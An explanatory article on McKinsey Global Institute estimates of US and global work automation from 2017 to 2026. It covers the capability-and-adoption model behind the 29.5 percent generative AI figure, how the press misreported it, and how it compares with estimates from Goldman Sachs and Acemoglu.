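# Kweilin Ellingrud's generative AI estimates and McKinsey's automation forecasts, 2017 to 2026

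## How McKinsey's 2017 model estimates the automation of work

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Since January 2017, it has published estimates of how much paid work machines could take over, and by when. In July 2023, it estimated that machines could take over 29.5 percent of all hours worked in the United States by 2030. The estimate was 21.5 percent without generative AI, which is AI such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, code or other content.

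Both numbers come from the same model, which estimates what share of the hours people now spend on tasks at work will be automated by a given year. The estimate allows for the time it takes to build the machines, their cost compared with a worker's wage, and how slowly employers adopt them. The percentages do not measure how many people will be out of work.

*Generative AI and the future of work in America* (Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2023) lists Kweilin Ellingrud first among the six people it credits with leading the research. She signed a *Fortune* article that August (Chui, Ellingrud and Padhi, 2023) as a senior partner and director of the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) in Minneapolis, and she was still a director when MGI published *Agents, robots, and us* in November 2025. She said on McKinsey's podcast that they did the study when they did because the country was coming out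 of three years of pandemic turmoil in the workforce and generative AI had "burst onto the scene" about six months earlier.

MGI set out the method in *A future that works* (January 2017) and used it again in *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (November 2017) and *The future of work in America* (July 2019). Ellingrud was not an author of any of these, but two of her 2023 co-authors had worked on the 2017 reports, Michael Chui on both and Saurabh Sanghvi on the second. Ellingrud and colleagues write that their foundational method and assumptions "remain consistent" with the earlier work, with some additions and refinements, so the 29.5 percent is best understood as the result of a new run of the earlier model.

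### From jobs to activities to capabilities

The 2017 researchers split each occupation into work activities and asked whether a machine could do each activity, rather than the whole job. They used occupational data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and O*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. Their analysis covered about 800 occupations and 2,000 activities, and the 2023 version covers about 850 occupations and 2,100 activities.

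Kane (2017), in *A future that works*, a McKinsey slide deck with the same title as the report, splits the work of retail salespeople into greeting customers, answering questions about products, demonstrating features, cleaning the work area and processing sales. A machine that can process sales may not be able to do any of the other four.

To find out what a machine would need for each activity, MGI drew up a list of 18 human capabilities:

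| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Sensory | Sensory perception |
| Cognitive | Retrieving information; recognizing known patterns; generating novel patterns; logical reasoning and problem solving; optimizing and planning; creativity; articulating or displaying output; coordination with multiple agents |
| Natural language | Generating language; understanding language |
| Social and emotional | Sensing emotion; reasoning about it; producing a fitting emotional response |
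| Physical | Fine motor skill; gross motor skill; navigation; mobility |

The researchers then rated the level of each capability that every activity requires, using four levels: not needed, below the median human, roughly the median, or the top quarter of people. Cleaning a shop floor plausibly requires mobility and gross motor skill but no creativity. Answering a customer's question requires using language and retrieving facts.

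Some capabilities matter far more than others because so much work depends on them. Kane gives the share of US working time that goes to activities needing each capability at the median level or above. Recognizing known patterns and generating natural language come top, and the two highest shares are 67 and 46 percent. At the other end of the list are capabilities that matter for only 2 percent of working time. (The shares add up to far more than 100 because one activity can need several capabilities.)

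Experts then estimate when machines will reach each level of each capability, and the model compares those dates with the levels an activity requires. An activity becomes technically automatable only when machines have reached the required level in every capability it needs, so the last capability to get there determines the date. For example, a robot that understands every question a customer asks still can't restock shelves if it can't find its way between them.

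The model is therefore much more sensitive to some changes in the experts' forecasts than to others. If the experts bring forward the date for a capability that half of all work requires, the automation dates of many activities can move earlier at once, as happened with language in 2023. The dates don't change for activities that also depend on later improvements in robots' dexterity or mobility.

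### Four stages between a capability and a workplace

A machine that could do an activity in a laboratory does not yet do anyone's work. MGI therefore puts each activity through four stages, which the technical appendix to McKinsey's June 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, sets out again:

1. **Technical feasibility.** Machines reach the required level in all the capabilities that the activity needs.
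2. **Solution development.** Someone combines those capabilities into a product that works for this particular activity. Speech recognition existed well before a usable system for taking restaurant orders, for example.
3. **Economic feasibility.** The machine has to cost less than the wage of the person who does the activity now.
4. **Adoption.** Employers buy the machine and put it to use, some of them quickly and most of them not.

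For the fourth stage MGI uses a standard formula from marketing research, the Bass diffusion curve, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how new consumer products spread:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Here F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted after t years. The coefficient of innovation, p, measures how readily employers adopt on their own initiative, and the coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly they respond to others who have adopted. Those who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of p + qF(t). When q is much larger than p, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again.

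Setting F(t) to one half and solving for t gives the time to half adoption:

t½ = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

MGI fitted the curve to the spread of earlier technologies and got about 5 years to half adoption in its early scenario and about 16 in its late one. To get a feel for the parameters, take p = 0.03 and q = 0.58, which give 5.0 years, and p = 0.01 and q = 0.18, which give 15.8. (These values are picked for illustration and are not MGI's own.)

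The formula has to account for regulation, union contracts, management inertia and the cost of reorganizing an office with only two parameters, p and q. It also assumes that F(t) approaches 1 as t grows, meaning that once a machine passes the wage test, every eventual adopter will use it and only the timing is uncertain. The curve was fitted to technologies that did spread, so it is little help in forecasting ones that stall.

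### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In 2020 a company starts selling a machine that can do one activity as well as a person. It costs $28 an hour to run, and that cost falls by 16 percent a year. The workers who do the activity earn $15 an hour.

The machine costs $23.52 an hour after one year, $19.76 after two, $16.60 after three and $13.94 after four. It becomes cheaper than the worker in the fourth year, so adoption starts in 2024. Half of the eventual adopters have the machine 5 to 16 years later, between 2029 and 2040.

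In this model, low pay delays the automation of a job, even where the work is technically easy to automate. If the workers earned $40 an hour, the machine would pass the test on the day it went on sale, but at $10 an hour it would not pass until the sixth year.

In 2030, six years after the machine became the cheaper option, 65 percent of eventual adopters have it under the illustrative fast parameters above, compared with 10 percent under the slow ones. The technology, price and wage are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from assumptions about how fast employers follow one another.

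The gap between MGI's early and late scenarios comes from several assumptions. A McKinsey slide defines the early scenario as "aggressive" on all the key parameters, which are technical potential, integration timelines, economic feasibility and diffusion rates. The late scenario sets these parameters for later adoption. For the United States in 2030, the early scenario gives 55.3 percent and the late scenario 3.7 percent, which average to the widely cited 29.5 percent. Ellingrud and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and call the range "very wide".

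The average of the early and late scenarios, 29.5 percent, deserves less weight than it usually gets. The early scenario requires everything to go fast at once, the late one requires everything to go slowly, and neither has a probability attached. The midpoint between these extremes is a reasonable choice if a single number is needed, but averaging them doesn't make 29.5 percent more likely than 20 or 40.

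### Technical potential, adoption share and job loss

The model produces two kinds of percentage, and readers tend to turn both into a third.

*Technical potential* is the share of work hours that could in theory be automated by "adapting currently demonstrated technology," in Kane's words, whether or not anyone does so. It depends only on the model's first stage. In 2017 MGI estimated it at about half of all work hours worldwide, but did not forecast that half of all work would soon disappear.

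*Adoption share*, such as the 29.5 percent, is the model's projection of the share of work hours that machines will have taken over by a given year, after all four stages. One can think of it as a sum over activities. Each activity adds the hours people spend on it, multiplied by F for the number of years since the machine became cheaper, or zero if it isn't cheaper yet.

*Job loss* is a fall in the number of people employed, and it depends on how much work there is to do, which neither percentage measures.

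Technical potential and adoption can be far apart, as with the machine in the example. All the hours spent on its activity count toward technical potential from 2020, but its adoption share is zero until 2024 and anywhere from 10 to 65 percent in 2030. Someone who read technical potential as a forecast for 2023 would have expected people to have stopped doing the activity by then, when no employer had reason to buy the machine.

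The adoption share alone does not determine how many jobs are lost. Suppose ten clerks work 40 hours a week each, and machines take over 30 percent of the work, which makes the adoption share 30 percent. That leaves 280 hours of work for people. If the office has no more work than before, seven clerks can do what remains. If cheaper service brings in 43 percent more work, the office still needs all ten. Management could also keep all ten on shorter hours.

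MGI estimates the demand for work separately. Ellingrud and colleagues start from government projections of employment by occupation and add the effects of seven forces, including rising incomes, an aging population, infrastructure spending and efforts to cut greenhouse-gas emissions. They project that declining occupational groups will lose about 6.0 million jobs between 2022 and 2030, while the other groups gain 12.7 million. They therefore expect more Americans to be working at the end of the decade, even with machines taking over nearly 30 percent of today's work hours.

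The report also uses a fourth quantity, the occupational transition, which is a move to a different occupation by a worker whose current one is shrinking. An administrative assistant who becomes an office manager has made a transition, but one who takes a similar post with another employer has not. The report expects 12 million transitions by 2030. This does not mean that 12 million people will be left unemployed, though some may spend time out of work between jobs. Workers in low-wage jobs are expected to need the most transitions.

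The press had trouble with these distinctions from the start. Fortune (2023) reported that for people who stay in their jobs, "30% of their work hours will be automated away by generative A.I." This applies an economy-wide average to each worker, credits generative AI with the full 29.5 points when it accounts for 8, and presents the middle of a range as a certainty. The same article quotes the report's warning that automation adoption "is not the same as eliminating jobs". MGI's wording was also misleading. The report's summary page says activities covering "up to 30 percent" of hours "could be automated" by 2030, which wrongly suggests that the figure is a maximum and that it measures what is technically possible.

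### The limits that MGI admits

Ellingrud and colleagues restrict the analysis to activities that are "available and well defined" at the date of the report, so the model excludes work that does not exist yet. If companies hire people to check what AI systems write, the calculation leaves out those hours. An adoption share of 29.5 percent in 2030 would not mean that people work 29.5 percent fewer hours, because the share is a percentage of the work done in the early 2020s, and people may fill the freed time with something else.

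MGI also counts only first-order effects. Its model uses wages to estimate when employers will adopt machines, but leaves out how adoption then changes wages. In the example, suppose the first wave of automation leaves more people competing for the remaining jobs and pushes pay down from $15 to $13 an hour. The machine, at $13.94 in the fourth year, would then cost more than a worker, and adoption would have to wait until the fifth. A shortage of workers can have the opposite effect, raising pay and bringing adoption forward. This is plausible in an economy with as many unfilled jobs as the United States had in early 2023, about ten million.

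To estimate the effect on productivity, Ellingrud and colleagues also assume that automation replaces labor but doesn't otherwise improve performance, which they call a conservative assumption. The estimate therefore leaves out any gain from machines making fewer mistakes than people or working through the night. Employers would presumably pay for those advantages, so they might buy a machine before its hourly cost drops below the wage.

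The model's reliance on expert judgment is the limitation that matters most for the history of these forecasts. The inventory of activities comes from government data and the diffusion curve from past technologies, but the dates at which machines will match people at language, reasoning or handling objects are experts' estimates. Nobody can check such a date until it has nearly arrived. The early and late scenarios allow for some error, but only as much as the experts thought necessary at the time, and any mistake affects all the later stages. If an activity's technical date is ten years too late, the activity will also enter the wage test and the adoption curve too late, however carefully MGI has fitted p and q.

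## Estimates for 2030 made before generative AI, 2017 to 2021

In *A future that works* (January 2017), the earliest date experts gave for a machine understanding language as well as the median person was 2027. MGI kept using the experts' dates until 2023, when it revised them for generative AI. Its earlier estimates for 2030 therefore describe an economy in which machines process payments and move boxes, while people still do most of the explaining, advising and persuading.

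### Half of today's work by about 2055

In January 2017 MGI estimated that existing machines could technically do about half of the world's work, measured in hours. That was the work of roughly 1.2 billion people, who earned $14.6 trillion a year. The share for the United States was 46 percent. Machines could do every activity in fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but they could do at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations.

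MGI also estimated when employers would actually be using machines on this scale. In its midpoint scenario, machines would do half of today's work by 2055. The early and late scenarios moved that date to about 2035 and 2075.

A forty-year range is hard to prove wrong. In 2017, people who expected rapid automation and people who expected little of it before they retired could both have cited the same report.

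### Fifteen percent of the world's work by 2030

MGI released *Jobs lost, jobs gained* at the end of November 2017, though the full report is dated December. It covered 46 countries and estimated how widely automation would be adopted by 2030. The estimated adoption share was almost zero in the late scenario and 30 percent in the early scenario, with a midpoint of 15 percent.

The midpoint was 9 percent for India, 16 percent for China, 23 percent for the United States, 24 percent for Germany and 26 percent for Japan. India had a higher technical potential for automation than the United States, at 52 percent compared with 46 percent, but its projected adoption was far lower, mainly because automation takes longer to become cheaper than labor where wages are low.

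In the early scenario, the share for the United States was 44 percent. MGI also converted these shares into numbers of workers, 39 million at the midpoint and 73 million in the early scenario, and American newspapers mostly reported those numbers.

MGI converted hours to workers by counting each full-time job's worth of automated hours as one displaced worker. The 46 countries had a workforce of about 2.7 billion. Fifteen percent of that is about 400 million and 30 percent is about 800 million, while the late scenario gave only about 10 million. The headcounts are therefore the adoption shares multiplied by the workforce, and they add no evidence. As with the ten clerks earlier, a displaced worker in this count need not mean a lost job.

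In the "jobs gained" half of the report, MGI estimated that new demand would create between 555 million and 890 million jobs by 2030. The largest source was rising incomes, mostly in emerging economies, which MGI expected to add at least 250 million jobs as people bought more goods and services. Higher spending on health and education as incomes rose would add another 50 to 85 million, health care and related work for aging populations 80 to 130 million, and developing and running new technology 20 to 50 million. Much of the rest depended on choices by governments and households, such as whether to build more infrastructure and housing, or to pay for child care and cooking that family members had done for free.

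These gains comfortably exceed the 400 million jobs lost at the midpoint, but not always the 800 million lost in the early scenario. If only 555 million jobs appeared in that scenario, the shortfall would be 245 million, not counting the young people who will have joined the workforce by then. The reassuring conclusion therefore depends on automation going no faster than the midpoint, or on governments and households spending much more than current trends suggest.

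MGI said it was exploring scenarios, not making a forecast. It did not know how fast employers would adopt machines or whether the people who lost work would be able to do the new jobs. It had also counted only some sources of new work, leaving out occupations that nobody had invented yet. It estimated that between 75 million and 375 million people, or 3 to 14 percent of the workforce, might have to move to a different category of occupation. For the United States, the range was 16 million to 54 million, with the upper end equal to about a third of the country's workforce.

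That is a fair account of what the model can do, but it did little to help readers. MGI gave no probabilities for the scenarios, so anyone who needed a number had to pick one.

### How 800 million became a prediction

Most of the press reported the largest estimate. Bloomberg's *Robots Are Coming for Jobs of as Many as 800 Million Worldwide* (2017) opened with the early scenario and then gave 400 million as the number if the rise of robots was "less rapid". The 400 million figure was the midpoint, and the cautious estimate was close to zero, but a reader would naturally take 400 million for the cautious estimate.

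On the same day, Meyer (2017) wrote in *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs*, published in *Fortune*, that between 400 million and 800 million jobs "will be automated by 2030". A week or two later, Gray (2017) kept the word "might" in *The robots are coming*, an article for the World Economic Forum, and described the loss of 800 million jobs as the report's "alarming conclusion". The trade press went furthest, with a Robotics and Automation News article headlined *Robotics and automation to replace 800 million human workers by 2030*. The headline omits both "may" and "as many as", although the article's first sentence includes "as many as".

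HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, made a different mistake when it reported that automation "could take over a third of U.S. and German jobs" by 2030. MGI had estimated that up to a third of workers there might have to change occupation, a smaller group than those whose work machines would take over. HR Dive also wrote that nearly 14 percent of the global population "will have to change jobs entirely", whereas MGI had said that 14 percent of workers might have to. The site did include a remark by Michael Chui, the report's lead author, that most economies would replace the lost jobs.

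MGI deserves some of the blame. Its summary said that automation could displace between 400 million and 800 million people, a range that starts at the midpoint and leaves out the late scenario. Meyer repeated that range but wrote "will" where MGI had written "could". If MGI had written "between 10 million and 800 million", there would probably have been fewer headlines, or more careful ones.

### The same midpoint, county by county

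*The future of work in America* (July 2019) applied the midpoint scenario to the mix of occupations in more than 3,000 US counties. It added local detail but used the same automation inputs as the 2017 report. When McKinsey published revised expert dates in June 2023, it compared them directly with those of 2017. Because the 2019 report reused the earlier inputs, its national share stayed at about 23 percent, or some 39 million jobs on the 2017 count, and it is not an independent check on the 2017 estimate.

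*Automation Will Affect How and Where People Work* (2019), a summary by the Institute for Supply Management, a US association for purchasing managers, gives displacement of 22 to 27 percent for most counties, with the lowest rates in urban areas and the highest in rural ones. Displacement was above 25 percent in about 500 counties, most of them rural, compared with just over 20 percent in Washington, DC, and Durham, North Carolina. Rural counties have a larger share of their workers in factories and food service and a smaller share in professional jobs. They could also expect less new work, because MGI expected 25 cities to capture about 60 percent of the country's job growth through 2030.

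Education affected workers' exposure to automation more than location did. People with no more than a high school diploma were four times as likely as people with a bachelor's degree to hold a highly automatable job. Hispanic workers had the highest projected displacement rate of any ethnic group, at about 25 percent. Projected job losses were heaviest in office support, food service, factory production, and retail and customer service.

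These results are less precise than they look on a map. The typical rural and urban county differ by about five percentage points, but the national midpoint and early scenarios differ by 21, and the 2019 report mapped only the midpoint. MGI's ranking of counties is more reliable than its estimate for any one county, because the ranking depends mostly on who works where, which the government measures.

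*The future of work after COVID-19* (February 2021), which Ellingrud co-wrote, looked at eight large economies after a year of remote work and online shopping. MGI expected up to 25 percent more occupational transitions in advanced economies than it had before the pandemic. For the United States, it expected about 17 million between 2018 and 2030, or one worker in ten. (The 2023 report's figure of 12 million starts from 2022, so the two are not directly comparable.) The increase came mainly from customer service and food service, where MGI thought many of the jobs lost in 2020 would not return, and not from machines becoming more capable.

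### The work that looked safe

All these reports named roughly the same kinds of work as hard to automate: managing people, applying expertise and dealing with customers or colleagues. The reasoning goes back to January 2017, when MGI sorted US working time into seven types of activity and estimated the technical potential of each:

| Type of activity | Share of US working time | Technical potential |
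|---|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | 7% | 9% |
| Applying expertise to decisions, planning and creative work | 14% | 18% |
| Dealing with customers, colleagues and others | 16% | 20% |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 12% | 26% |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% |
| Physical work in predictable settings | 18% | 81% |

Multiplying the two columns and adding the results gives the national figure of 46 percent. Data work and predictable physical work account for more than 36 of those 46 points. Managing, applying expertise and dealing with people take up 37 percent of working time but account for only about 6 points.

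Language explains much of this. A lawyer who advises a client, for example, has to follow what the client says. Chui and two colleagues had estimated in the *McKinsey Quarterly* in November 2015 how much depended on it. If machines came to understand language as well as the median person, they wrote, a further 13 percent of US work activities would become automatable, on top of the 45 percent that already were. (Language is not the only obstacle. Managing a team also takes some sense of how people feel, which the experts dated separately.)

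Because the earliest date was 2027, the model could project little automation of this work by 2030. If machines reached the median in 2027 and a company began selling a product cheaper than a lawyer a year later, employers would have two years to adopt it by 2030. With the illustrative fast parameters used earlier, about 10 percent of eventual adopters would have it by then. If the experts had put the date four years earlier, employers would have had six years and the share would be 65 percent. Professional work therefore appeared safe from automation up to 2030 largely because of one date estimated by experts, which MGI had no way to test in 2017.

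The US figures from the four reports measure different things. The 23 percent adoption share from late 2017 is the one to compare with MGI's 2023 estimate without generative AI, which was 21.5 percent.

| Report | What it measures | US figure |
|---|---|---|
| *A future that works* (January 2017) | Technical potential | 46% of work hours |
| *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (late 2017) | Adoption share by 2030, midpoint scenario | 23% of work hours, equal to 39 million full-time workers |
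| *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (late 2017) | Adoption share by 2030, early scenario | 44% of work hours, equal to 73 million full-time workers |
| *The future of work in America* (July 2019) | Displacement by 2030 in most counties, midpoint scenario | 22 to 27% of jobs |
| *The future of work after COVID-19* (February 2021) | Occupational transitions, 2018 to 2030 | About 17 million workers |

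## The 2023 revision from 21.5 to 29.5 percent

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (June 2023) moved the experts' date for language from 2027 to 2023. A month later, Ellingrud and her co-authors published a US estimate that took account of generative AI and put the adoption share for 2030 at 29.5 percent.

### Earlier dates for machine capabilities

The experts brought forward their dates for a wide range of capabilities, but language mattered most. McKinsey says that activities taking up a quarter of all working time depend on understanding it. Worldwide technical potential rose from about half of work hours to between 60 and 70 percent. For the United States, Ellingrud and colleagues put the rise at 18 points, from 44 to 62 percent. (They give the old language date as "around 2028", a year later than the June report does.)

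The 18-point jump should not have surprised MGI, because in 2015 Chui and two colleagues had estimated that median-level language understanding would make a further 13 percent of US work activities automatable. If they were right, language accounts for about 13 of the 18 points and other capabilities for the rest. This split is crude because the two estimates are eight years apart, but it supports the model, since MGI had a good idea of what would follow if machines learned to handle language, even though it was wrong about when that would happen.

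With the new dates, McKinsey also forecast that by 2045, within a range of 2030 to 2060, machines would do half of the work people did worldwide in 2023. It gave its previous estimate as about 2053, with a range of 2035 to 2070, although MGI had published 2055 in January 2017. McKinsey calls the change "roughly a decade", but 2053 to 2045 is eight years. The old estimate also refers to the work people did in 2016, so the two are not exactly comparable.

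The adoption curve seems to have stayed the same. Ellingrud and colleagues describe their basic assumptions as consistent with the earlier reports, and McKinsey attributes faster adoption to higher technical potential. The July report adds that generative AI tools are relatively cheap and easy to access and integrate. In the model, easy integration shortens solution development, and a low price lets a product undercut the worker's wage sooner. Easy access could also make employers imitate one another faster, but there is no sign that MGI changed p or q to reflect this.

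Employers in the 2023 model therefore start adopting the technology earlier than in the 2017 model, but they adopt it no faster once they start. That choice was defensible because, although ChatGPT had spread among the public faster than almost any earlier product, trying a free chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a claims department around one.

### Where the eight points come from

Ellingrud and colleagues show how much generative AI adds to each of the two scenarios behind the 29.5 percent, which is 15 points in the early one and 1 point in the late one. Subtracting these gives the range without generative AI:

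| Scenario for 2030 | Without generative AI | Added by generative AI | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | about 40% | 15 points | 55.3% |
| Late | about 3% | 1 point | 3.7% |
| Midpoint | 21.5% | 8 points | 29.5% |

Nearly all of the eight-point rise comes from the early scenario. In the late scenario, generative AI makes almost no difference to automation by 2030.

The shape of the adoption curve explains much of this imbalance. In the earlier example of a product that does a lawyer's work, a four-year head start raised the share of eventual adopters who had it by 2030 from 10 to 65 percent under the fast parameters, but would raise it only from 2 to 10 percent under the slow ones. MGI's late scenario also assumes slow product development and slow cost declines, which would keep many products from passing the wage test before 2030.

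Generative AI widened the range for 2030 from about 38 points to about 52. McKinsey also said that the gap between the early and late dates had narrowed since 2017, which it took as a sign of greater confidence. The range can widen while the gap in dates narrows because, in the early scenario, 2030 now falls on the steep part of the curve, where a small difference in dates makes a large difference in the share. But the greater confidence is hard to justify, because the experts' earliest date for language had just turned out to be four years too late, which is normally a reason to widen a range.

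The scenarios also differ from each other by much more than generative AI changes the estimate. The early scenario without generative AI is about 40 percent, well above the 29.5 percent midpoint with it. The 2030 figure therefore depends more on how fast employers adopt machines and how fast costs fall than on whether generative AI is included.

### The 21.5 percent was new in 2023

The 21.5 percent figure comes from running the 2023 model without generative AI, and is not MGI's old forecast. MGI published a midpoint of 23 percent for the United States in late 2017 and used it again in 2019. The rise from that published figure to 29.5 percent is 6.5 points, rather than the 8 points measured from 21.5 percent.

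The other baselines were also slightly lower than in 2017. Technical potential without generative AI fell from 46 to 44 percent, and the early scenario fell from 44 to about 40 percent. The changing workforce is a plausible reason. Ellingrud and colleagues weight each occupation by its employment in 2022. Over the previous three years, many people had left food service, sales, office support and factory work, while managerial, professional and transportation jobs had grown. When workers leave easily automated jobs, the national average falls even if none of the experts' dates change. Other updates to the inputs may also have contributed.

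For measuring the effect of generative AI, 21.5 percent is the better baseline because it and the 29.5 percent estimate use the same workforce and year. However, it differs from what MGI was forecasting publicly before ChatGPT.

### Lawyers, teachers and engineers

The estimates changed most for work that had looked safe from automation in 2017. Worldwide, McKinsey raised the technical potential for automating the management and development of people from 16 to 49 percent, and for automating the application of expertise by 34 percentage points. The estimates for physical work changed much less, because being able to write well doesn't make a system better at physical tasks such as lifting boxes.

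US adoption by 2030 followed the same pattern. Generative AI added 14 to 16 points to the midpoint for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) professionals, educators, creative workers, and business and legal professionals, and 3 to 9 points for the other 13 occupational groups. Lawyers and judges had the largest increase of the occupations listed, at 22 points. Ellingrud and colleagues expect lawyers to use generative AI to search case law for precedents and to write first drafts of standard documents, which the lawyers then edit.

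Economists had often found that automation falls hardest on people with the least education. Generative AI reverses this, according to Ellingrud and her co-authors, although they add that other machines continue to affect low-wage work. Their own job projections show how much that qualification matters:

| Occupational group | Workers in 2022 | Added to the adoption share by generative AI | Change in demand for workers, 2022 to 2030 |
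|---|---|---|---|
| STEM professionals | 7.9 million | 14 to 16 points | +23% |
| Creatives and arts management | 2.2 million | 14 to 16 points | +11% |
| Business and legal professionals | 16.0 million | 14 to 16 points | +7% |
| Education and workforce training | 9.9 million | 14 to 16 points | +3% |
| Production work | 13.3 million | 3 to 9 points | −1% |
| Food services | 13.7 million | 3 to 9 points | −2% |
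| Customer service and sales | 14.7 million | 3 to 9 points | −13% |
| Office support | 20.1 million | 3 to 9 points | −18% |

The four groups expected to shrink are all less affected by generative AI than the four it affects most, which are expected to grow. STEM grows because companies in every industry are expected to keep buying software and hiring people to run it. Office support shrinks because older software already handles routine data work and fewer people come into an office. The projected job losses include 1.6 million clerks, 830,000 retail salespeople, 710,000 administrative assistants and 630,000 cashiers.

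Ellingrud and colleagues estimate that 11.8 million workers may have to change occupation by 2030, about 9 million of them to a different occupational group. Almost 10 million of the transitions come from the four shrinking groups. The total exceeds those groups' net loss of 6 million jobs because occupations can shrink even within a growing group. Business and legal work, for example, gains jobs overall but accounts for about 676,000 transitions, some of them probably among paralegals.

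Low-wage workers are the most exposed, but the risk is not highest for the lowest paid. People earning between $30,800 and $38,200 a year are up to 14 times as likely as the highest earners to need a new occupation, while the figure for those earning less than $30,800 is 10 times. MGI's explanation is that replacing the lowest-paid workers may not save money, as in the earlier example of the machine that had to undercut a $10 wage. In *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says*, Confino (2023) called this a "chilling admission".

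### Why the model could not find mass unemployment

Ellingrud and colleagues based total employment in 2030 on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for 2021 to 2031, which assume full employment in the target year, rather than forecasting it themselves. They applied the bureau's growth rates to 2022 employment, then used their own model to estimate how the mix of occupations would change.

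The model can therefore show office clerks losing jobs and nurses gaining them, but not a national shortage of work. If automation removed more jobs than expected from one group, the loss would not appear as unemployment, because the model takes its employment total from elsewhere. The bureau published the projections in 2022, too early to account for ChatGPT's effect on the labor market.

*Generative AI and the future of work in America* acknowledges that it does not predict total employment and cannot rule out job losses, at least in the short term. It also says that the research does not lead to the conclusion that generative AI will wipe out jobs. That is true, but it is very weak evidence either way, because the research couldn't have led to the opposite conclusion. Readers will probably still take it as evidence that job losses are unlikely. The estimates of which occupations will grow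 or shrink relative to others are more informative.

The productivity estimate also depends on people finding new work. Ellingrud and colleagues say that all automation together could raise US productivity growth to between 3 and 4 percent a year through 2030, with generative AI contributing 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The lower end assumes that workers use their freed time as productively as the average worker did in 2022, and the upper end assumes that they match 2030 productivity levels.

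These figures are largely the adoption shares converted into annual growth rates. MGI multiplies the number of full-time workers that automation replaces by output per worker and adds the result to GDP. If machines do 29.5 percent of today's work and everyone they replace keeps producing as much as before, output rises by 29.5 percent over eight years, or about 3.3 percent a year. The same calculation with 21.5 percent gives 2.5 percent a year, so generative AI adds about 0.8 percentage points. Both results fall within MGI's ranges, even though this simplified calculation ignores changes in the mix of jobs.

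The productivity forecast is therefore as uncertain as the adoption share. The same shortcut gives growth of about 0.5 percent a year in the late scenario and about 5.7 percent in the early one. US productivity growth had averaged 1.4 percent a year since 2005, so growth of 3 to 4 percent would be remarkable, and it would require nearly all the displaced workers to find equally productive work quickly.

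### How Ellingrud presented the result

In *Generative AI*, a McKinsey podcast episode about the July report, Ellingrud said there would be more jobs than today, and that on average they would pay better but require more education. She gave population trends, consumption and economic growth as the reasons. However, MGI took the growth in total employment from the government as an input.

Ellingrud and her colleagues also gave slightly larger figures for the effect of generative AI elsewhere than the 8 points in the report. In *Fortune*, Chui, Ellingrud and McKinsey's North America head, Asutosh Padhi, rounded the two shares to 21 and 30 percent, a difference of 9 points. On the podcast, Ellingrud said that generative AI alone could automate "almost 10 percent of tasks". The *Fortune* article, *Will generative A.I. be good for U.S. workers?* (2023), also described 21 percent as the estimate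 from before generative AI arrived, although the estimate published at that time was 23 percent. It presented the 3 to 4 percent as growth in GDP, which also depends on how many hours people work, whereas the report gives it as growth in productivity.

A more serious problem is that Ellingrud conflated two findings. Right after giving the figure for generative AI, she told McKinsey's podcast host that its impact was "much more concentrated on lower-wage jobs". In the report, low-wage workers face the most occupational transitions from all causes combined, while generative AI adds most to the automation of professional work. She later called the 14-fold gap the finding that shocked her most, because she had expected automation to affect people more equally.

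Her co-author Saurabh Sanghvi gave a better summary in the same conversation. He pointed out that the 21 percent from before generative AI affected the findings more than the recent increase did, and mentioned robots and ordering kiosks in fast-food restaurants. The forecast would include most of the 12 million transitions even without ChatGPT. He also said that 21 and 29 percent came from a midpoint scenario, but neither the podcast nor the *Fortune* article gives the full range of 3.7 to 55.3 percent.

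### Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu

Four months before MGI's July report, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 percent. The bank's later summary, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, puts the share of tasks that AI could automate at around 25 percent in advanced economies and 10 to 20 percent in emerging ones.

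The closeness of Goldman's 25 percent to MGI's 29.5 percent is a coincidence. Goldman's figure covers what AI could "ultimately" do, with no deadline, while MGI's covers automation by every kind of machine through 2030. The closest MGI equivalent is the 18-point rise in US technical potential. On that comparison, Goldman's economists expected somewhat more from AI than MGI expected from generative AI, though over an unlimited period.

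Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a far lower number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of US work tasks, close to Goldman's 25 percent. He assumed that employers would find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or about 4.6 percent of all tasks. He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

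Acemoglu differs from Goldman Sachs in what he assumes about profitability. Both start with similar shares of exposed tasks, but he excludes more than three quarters of his because automating them would not be profitable soon enough. The 23 percent he keeps is based on a study of computer vision, where companies often have to build and train a system for one particular job. That figure may be a poor guide to chatbots, which an employer can rent by the month and use for many jobs.

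MGI already applies a wage test, so profitability explains less of its disagreement with Acemoglu. Generative AI adds 8 points to MGI's adoption share by 2030, less than twice his 4.6 percent. The productivity estimates differ much more: by the shortcut used above, MGI's 8 points amount to roughly 6.6 percent of output by 2030, about nine times the 0.7 percent Acemoglu expects over a decade. Most of that gap comes from their assumptions about how much automating a task saves. MGI counts an automated hour as a whole hour of labor freed for other work. Acemoglu, drawing on early experiments with AI assistants, assumes that using AI for a task cuts its total cost by only about 15 percent.

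Acemoglu's assumption fits a lawyer who spends most of the afternoon correcting a chatbot's first draft, while MGI's fits a system that finishes the document without her. Correcting drafts was much more common in 2023, so MGI's productivity figure looked high for the tools of the time. But MGI's forecast was for 2030 and depended on how quickly it would become normal for systems to finish the work themselves.

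## Later estimates and the evidence so far, 2024 to 2026

After Ellingrud's July 2023 report, MGI estimated the US adoption share for 2030 at 30 percent in May 2024 and about 27 percent in November 2025. The best-known number from the November 2025 report, 57 percent, measures technical potential.

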